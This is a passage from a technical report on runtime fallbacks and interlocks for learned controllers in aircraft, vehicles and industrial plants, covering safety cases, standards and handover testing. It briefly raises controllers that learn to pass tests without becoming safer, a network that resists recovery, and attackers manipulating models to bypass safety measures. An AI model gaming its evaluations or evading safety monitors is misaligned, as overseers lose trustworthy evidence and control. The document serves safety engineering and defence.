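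The May 2016 rescue that Hobbs and colleagues describe shows how late a takeover can come. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The student's instructor, watching from another aircraft, first radioed him to recover at 12,500 feet. The system took over at 9,000 feet, at about the time of the instructor's third call, and they report that it recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the dive's average speed, the aircraft would have fallen 3,000 feet in little more than three seconds. A system that acted at the instructor's first call would have had more room, but it would also have interrupted many steep dives that pilots had under control. In another rescue of an unconscious pilot, reported by Popular Science, the system engaged at about 2,600 feet.

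Pilots can override the system, according to Defence Blog. This makes a spurious activation less dangerous, but an override helps only if the pilot is conscious and judges the danger correctly.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. DefenceTalk quotes Air Force figures of 34 F-16 ground collisions and 24 resulting deaths between 1992 and 2004. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such collisions. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these collisions.

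These counts are strong evidence that a simple, well-understood backup can save lives in service. They leave out unnecessary activations and crashes that the system failed to prevent, so they can't be used to calculate a spurious-trip rate or a failure rate. The record may also not apply to a learned controller. Unlike an unconscious pilot, a faulty network might resist the recovery or fly back towards the ground every time it regained control.

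In April 2024, the US defence research agency DARPA announced that learned controllers had flown a modified F-16, the X-62A, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the learned controller off, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights. This is encouraging evidence about the controller, but the dogfights did not test the fallback to the pilots.

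### A fallback that caused an injury

Driverless cars usually respond to a serious problem by stopping or pulling over. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet, according to California's Department of Motor Vehicles.

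Cruise told the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, in a recall report that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The car was designed to move out of traffic after a side impact. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that the cars would stay still after a similar crash.

The car detected the emergency correctly and carried out its fallback as designed, but the fallback was wrong for that situation. Counting missed alarms and spurious trips would not have revealed this. Ju and colleagues' humanoid must similarly choose between landing and falling, and in any plant with several safe states, a perception error can lead to the wrong one.

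### Cooling a data centre and running a distillation column

Control of an industrial plant is often easier to hand back, because many plants already have a conventional controller that can run them indefinitely. In August 2018, DeepMind described a learned system that controlled the cooling of several Google data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how possible changes to the cooling equipment would affect energy use. The system discarded low-confidence actions and checked the rest against limits set by the operators. Each data centre's own control system then checked the chosen action against a separate set of limits before carrying it out.

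Operators could switch from DeepMind's AI control to the conventional rules at any time, and the transition was smooth. DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30 per cent. It said it had deliberately kept the system within a narrower range of conditions than it could have used, giving up some savings for reliability. DeepMind did not report how often the limits blocked an action or how often control returned to the rules.

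A conventional controller is not always available to take over. In March 2022, the control-system maker Yokogawa and the chemicals company JSR announced that reinforcement learning had controlled a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. The controller kept the product within specification while using waste heat. Existing automatic control could not do this, so operators had been adjusting the valves by hand. A handover on this column would therefore require an operator who was ready and still in practice. The announcement did not include the number of interventions, and a 35-day run provides little evidence about rare faults.

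### What triggered the handovers?

Most of the handovers on real machines followed a prediction that the machine was about to cross a limit: a fall for the legged robots, a spill for the arm and a collision with the ground for the F-16.

People triggered the other handovers or could have. Ju and colleagues started their first humanoid handovers by hand, the X-62A's safety pilots could take control, and the data-centre operators could return to the conventional rules at any time. A person can notice problems that no designer listed, but is too slow to intervene during a flip that lasts one or two seconds.

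Detecting unfamiliar situations played a much smaller role. DeepMind's system used low confidence to reject individual actions, not to hand over control. Familiarity is only one of three parts of Ahmed and Begum's score, so their success on the real arm does not show how much familiarity contributed. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) gives the clearest example, a walking robot that switches to a balancing policy if its state looks unrecoverable or if the monitor's estimate is too uncertain. In simulation, the monitor reduced falls and raised no false alarms during normal walking or gentle pushes. It helped most when the walking policy's sensor data was noisy and incomplete. The hardware demonstration was qualitative, so it provides no failure or false-alarm rate for handovers triggered by uncertainty on a real robot.

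## Can a safety case rest on the interlock alone?

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a plant is safe enough for a particular use. The simplest one for a plant with a learned controller leaves the controller out:

1. Engineers have verified the interlock.
2. The interlock shares no parts with the learned controller.
3. It acts in time.
4. The state it forces the plant into is safe.
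5. The learned controller therefore needs no proof of its own.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, applies similar reasoning to aviation. It is mainly for drones containing a function, such as a neural network, not developed to aerospace standards. Designers may put a trustworthy monitor and backup around the function instead of proving it safe. They may also upgrade the function after certification with few changes to the approval. One of the standard's examples is ground-collision avoidance, which treats the pilot as the unproven function.

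That example works partly because pilots rarely need the system. The argument above leaves out how often the learned controller will need the interlock, and each of the argument's four premises can fail.

### Hazards missing from the list

Interlocks are fairly easy to verify because they are simple. On the simulated acetone plant, a tester could feed in a reading of 348 K and check that the heating stops and the emergency cooling starts. But such tests cover only hazards that somebody listed in advance, probably with conventional control in mind. Suppose a learned controller saves energy by swinging the reactor between 325 and 340 K every few minutes. The repeated expansion and contraction might eventually crack a weld, even though the temperature never reaches the trip point.

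Engineers reply that the hazard analysis should cover everything the actuators can do, not only what a sensible operator would do with them. For a heater and three valves, they can check every extreme setting and the fastest possible cycling. If any of these is dangerous, a physical restriction, such as a smaller heater or a timer that prevents rapid reversals, removes the hazard for any controller.

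ASTM also requires designers to work out where the protection applies:

coverage = (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …) ∩ (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …)

Each M is the set of conditions in which one monitor can detect trouble, and each R is the set in which one backup can recover. If a tank's monitor works up to 100 °C but its backup can recover only from temperatures below 90 °C, coverage ends at 90 °C. The aircraft may operate only within its coverage, and the standard provides no assurance outside it.

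Unforeseen behaviour can also make an interlock less reliable than its rating. Suppose an interlock fails on 1 in 200 slow temperature rises and 1 in 10 fast ones. If 5 per cent of rises are fast, it fails on about 1 per cent of all rises. If a learned controller makes half of them fast, the same interlock fails on over 5 per cent.

### Common-cause failure

In a common-cause failure, one event disables several protections, or creates a danger and disables the protection against it. If a learned controller overheats a reactor every year and the interlock fails once in 100 demands, nothing stops about one overheating a century. Now suppose that 1 overheating in 20 starts with a faulty thermometer that the interlock also reads. The interlock misses all of those, so the rate becomes

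0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.06 a year

or once in 17 years. Even perfect logic and valves would only improve this to once in 20 years. A shared valve has the same effect, because if it sticks, it can cause the overheating and then block the trip.

The usual reply is to separate the control and safety systems. The 61508 Association (2023), a British industry body, lists common-cause failure first among its reasons for separation under IEC 61511, the process-industry version of IEC 61508. Another is that engineers can change the control system more freely, which suits a controller that needs frequent retraining. The association notes that products combining the two systems are increasingly common. Separation within these products depends on measures such as separate processors and different software for control and safety.

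A backup controller on the plant's ordinary control computer provides weaker evidence of safety than a separate interlock. Marszal discusses how much risk reduction should be credited to such a layer in the *Kenexis Functional Safety Podcast*. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 limits the claimed reduction to a factor of ten unless engineers build the layer to the rules for safety systems.

Data and networks can also link the two systems. ASTM lets the backup use only data that a trusted component has checked, for instance by rejecting a compass heading outside 0 to 360 degrees. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, covers AI in the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. It warns that attackers could manipulate a model or its data to bypass safety measures, and recommends sending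 data out of the plant's network without giving the AI system permanent access back in. This works for a model that only gives advice, but a learned controller has to send commands, so engineers should at least keep it off the interlock's network.

### Faster than the designers expected

Designers set a trip point by working out how much conditions in the plant will change after the trip. Suppose the acetone reactor is safe up to 360 K, and its temperature keeps rising at the same rate for 20 s after a trip. If the temperature never rises faster than 0.5 K a second under the conventional loop, a trip at 348 K gives a peak of at most 358 K. A learned controller that combined full heating with a closed coolant valve might raise the temperature by 1 K a second, and the peak would then be 368 K, which is above the safe limit.

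Designing for the fastest temperature rise the actuators can cause solves this, but it can lead to spurious trips during normal operation. At 1 K a second, the trip would have to come at 340 K, which is also the highest target a supervisor may set on that plant. Limiting the heater's power would often be better. ASTM requires designers to account for the whole delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

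### When the safe state is not safe enough

A tokamak or a walking robot cannot simply switch off, and the Cruise taxi injured a pedestrian by carrying out its fallback as designed. The premise that the fallback is safe is much more plausible for a heated tank.

A shutdown that is safe at one plant may be dangerous at many plants at once. Suppose a company installs the same learned controller in 200 district-heating plants, and on an unusually cold morning the controller overheats the water in all of them. All 200 interlocks could trip correctly and leave a city without heat. Installing each update in a few plants first would reduce this risk, as would a backup controller that keeps the heat on.

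A human fallback also depends on practice. CISA warns that operators who rely on AI can lose the skills they need to run equipment manually. This loss would matter on the distillation column that Yokogawa and JSR automated, where manual control is the only fallback.

### How often will the controller need the interlock?

Each occasion on which a plant needs its interlock is a demand. When demands are rare,

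dangerous failures per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand

If an interlock fails once in 100 demands, a controller that causes one demand a year instead of one every ten years raises the rate of dangerous failures from 0.001 to 0.01 a year, which uses up a tenfold safety margin. To get back to 0.001, the owner would need an interlock that fails only once in 1,000 demands.

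Training can produce a controller that depends on its safety layer, as happened with some of Hamilton and colleagues' spacecraft controllers. *Process control systems*, an Instrumentation Tools forum post that cites IEC 61508, advises that control system failures should not place more demands on the protective system than its designers anticipated.

The multiplication breaks down when demands are frequent. Suppose hardware faults disable an interlock 0.02 times a year on average, and engineers test and repair it once a year. Each fault then stays hidden for about six months, which gives the failure probability of 0.01. At 12 demands a year, the multiplication predicts 0.12 dangerous failures a year, six times the rate at which the interlock breaks. In practice, the first accident would reveal the fault. If demands come at random, the yearly rate of such accidents is

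λ · [1 − (1 − e^(−Dτ)) / (Dτ)]

where λ is the yearly rate of hidden faults, D the number of demands a year and τ the time between tests in years.

| Demands per year | Simple multiplication | First accident after each fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.020 |

This is why IEC 61508 switches to dangerous failures per hour in high-demand mode, which the 2010 edition defines as more than one demand a year. The 0.02 failures a year here are about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is safety integrity level 1. With rare demands, the same hardware would be on the border of level 2. A retrained controller that causes a demand every month instead of every two years can therefore lower the level its interlock achieves, without any change to the interlock. The draft third edition, IEC (2025), defines low-demand, high-demand and continuous modes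 as separate terms.

The upper limit of 0.02 applies only to hardware faults that someone repairs after the first accident. If the interlock fails because its designers overlooked a situation, it will fail every time that situation occurs until someone corrects the design.

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the demand rate on the interlock is below 0.1 a year takes about 30 years of operation without a demand. Thirty similar plants could provide that evidence in one year if they all ran the same version of the learned controller under similar conditions. Retraining restarts the count unless engineers can show that the new version behaves like the old one. A backup controller prevents many demands from reaching the interlock. Handovers to it also give earlier warning that an update has made the learned controller worse.

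The argument therefore fails even if all four premises hold for the hazards on the list. The safety case does not have to prove that every command from the learned controller is safe, but it does need evidence of how often, and in what situations, the controller will rely on the interlock. ASTM likewise advises designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed function.

### What do current rules and guidance ask?

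The main standards accept an interlock as part of a safety case, but the ones that deal most directly with AI are unfinished.

The third edition of IEC 61508 is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) reports that voting on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026 and that the 2010 edition was still the published one. IEC lists requirements on common-cause failures among the changes to Part 2.

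The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* sorts software into three classes. Existing safety methods are enough for class I, class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for class III. The new edition would apply to class I, and to class II together with the requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. These classes concern software that performs a safety function, so an owner who leaves safety to a conventional interlock can avoid classifying the learned controller. The controller's failures still belong in the hazard analysis as a cause of demands on the interlock.

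IEC 61511 is at an earlier stage of revision. IEC (2026) still sells the 2016 edition with its 2017 amendment. Electrosuisse's *Jahresbericht 2025 TK 065* (2026), a Swiss standards committee's annual report, gives August 2026 as the planned date for the first committee draft of the next edition.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), published as TR 5469, covers the use of conventional safety functions to protect equipment that AI controls. It warns that continued learning undermines earlier verification, because the model's behaviour moves away from what engineers tested. As a technical report, it offers guidance and sets no requirements. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for Part 2 of its successor, TS 22440, covers the same arrangement. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when voting on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* closed in April 2026. The new IEC 61508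 could therefore come out before the document it relies on for class II software.

ASTM F3269 is the most specific about handovers, and ASTM lists the 2021 version as active. Besides the rules on coverage and delay, it requires designers to prevent harmful jolts when control switches and to ensure the backup is available when the monitor selects it. It also recommends setting an acceptable false-alarm rate and preventing chattering.

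The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. As adopted, it requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and whose behaviour can evolve. This requirement does not cover conventional interlocks, so manufacturers have a reason to keep machine learning out of the safety function. Machines with self-evolving control systems must still stay within their defined task and space of movement. Later amendments may have changed these duties.

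The guidance from CISA, published in December 2025 with eight partner agencies from seven countries in all, is voluntary. It asks operators of critical infrastructure to:

- provide a way back to conventional automation or manual control for every process that uses AI
- set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's performance falls too low
- limit active control by AI without a person involved
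- add the AI's possible failures, and ways to bypass or replace it, to existing safety procedures

CISA also notes that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure and that current AI standards mostly concern office and business computing.

### Testing a handover

In a handover, the monitor has to notice the problem, the switch has to transfer command, and the backup has to start correctly and recover the plant. ASTM describes four possible courses of events, and each one suggests a test:

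- The plant stays within the monitor's threshold, and no handover happens.
- The backup takes over, recovers the plant and returns control.
- The backup keeps the plant safe but cannot return control.
- The backup takes over, but the plant still breaks its limits.

The last outcome must never happen on the real plant. Engineers should look for it in a simulator to find where the coverage ends.

The main method is fault injection, or creating faults on purpose. On a heating plant, engineers might freeze a thermometer reading, delay it by two seconds, hold a valve at 20 per cent or replace the network's output with full power. They then record how long the monitor took to react, how close the plant came to its limit and whether the transfer caused a jolt. The safety layer needs the same tests, since ASTM requires designers to detect and handle failures in its components too. Some tests should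 combine faults, such as making a valve stick just as the backup takes over.

CISA recommends that operators test the AI first on dedicated test equipment, then on more realistic systems, and only then in production. The more realistic systems include hardware in the loop, where real control equipment runs against a simulated plant.

Drills on the real plant can find problems that a simulator leaves out, such as a corroded valve. A drill can be fairly safe if engineers temporarily move the handover threshold. On the factory's buffer tank, they could lower the upper limit from 85 to 70 °C for an hour and let the water reach it. The handover would use the real sensors, computer and boiler, but at 15 °C below the usual limit. This would test the switch and the backup, but not a recovery from 85 °C.

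Drills alone cannot show that handovers are reliable. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 fail, engineers would need 299 successful handovers in a row. At one drill a week, that would take almost six years. Simulated handovers therefore have to provide most of the evidence, and engineers can check the simulator by comparing its delays and peak temperatures with those measured in the drills.

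After each retraining, engineers need to repeat the fault tests and compare how often and how fast the new and old networks drive the plant towards a trip. If the interlock is truly separate from the controller, they don't need to repeat the tests of its sensor, logic and valve. According to IEC, Part 3 of the new IEC 61508 adds requirements on regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change. Those requirements are for safety software, but the practice also suits learned controllers.

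The tests also have to stay independent of training, or the controller may learn to pass them without becoming safer. For robots that improve themselves, Zhou and colleagues propose an outside evaluator whose tasks and scoring the improvement process cannot read, train on or change. When engineers add tests, they should either run them on older versions of the controller too or compare versions only on a fixed set of tests.

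Zheng and colleagues recommend recording the assumptions behind each learned component about sensor quality, delays and operating conditions, and updating the record along with the model. If someone later fits a slower thermometer, engineers can see from the record that the handover tests need repeating, even though the network has not changed.
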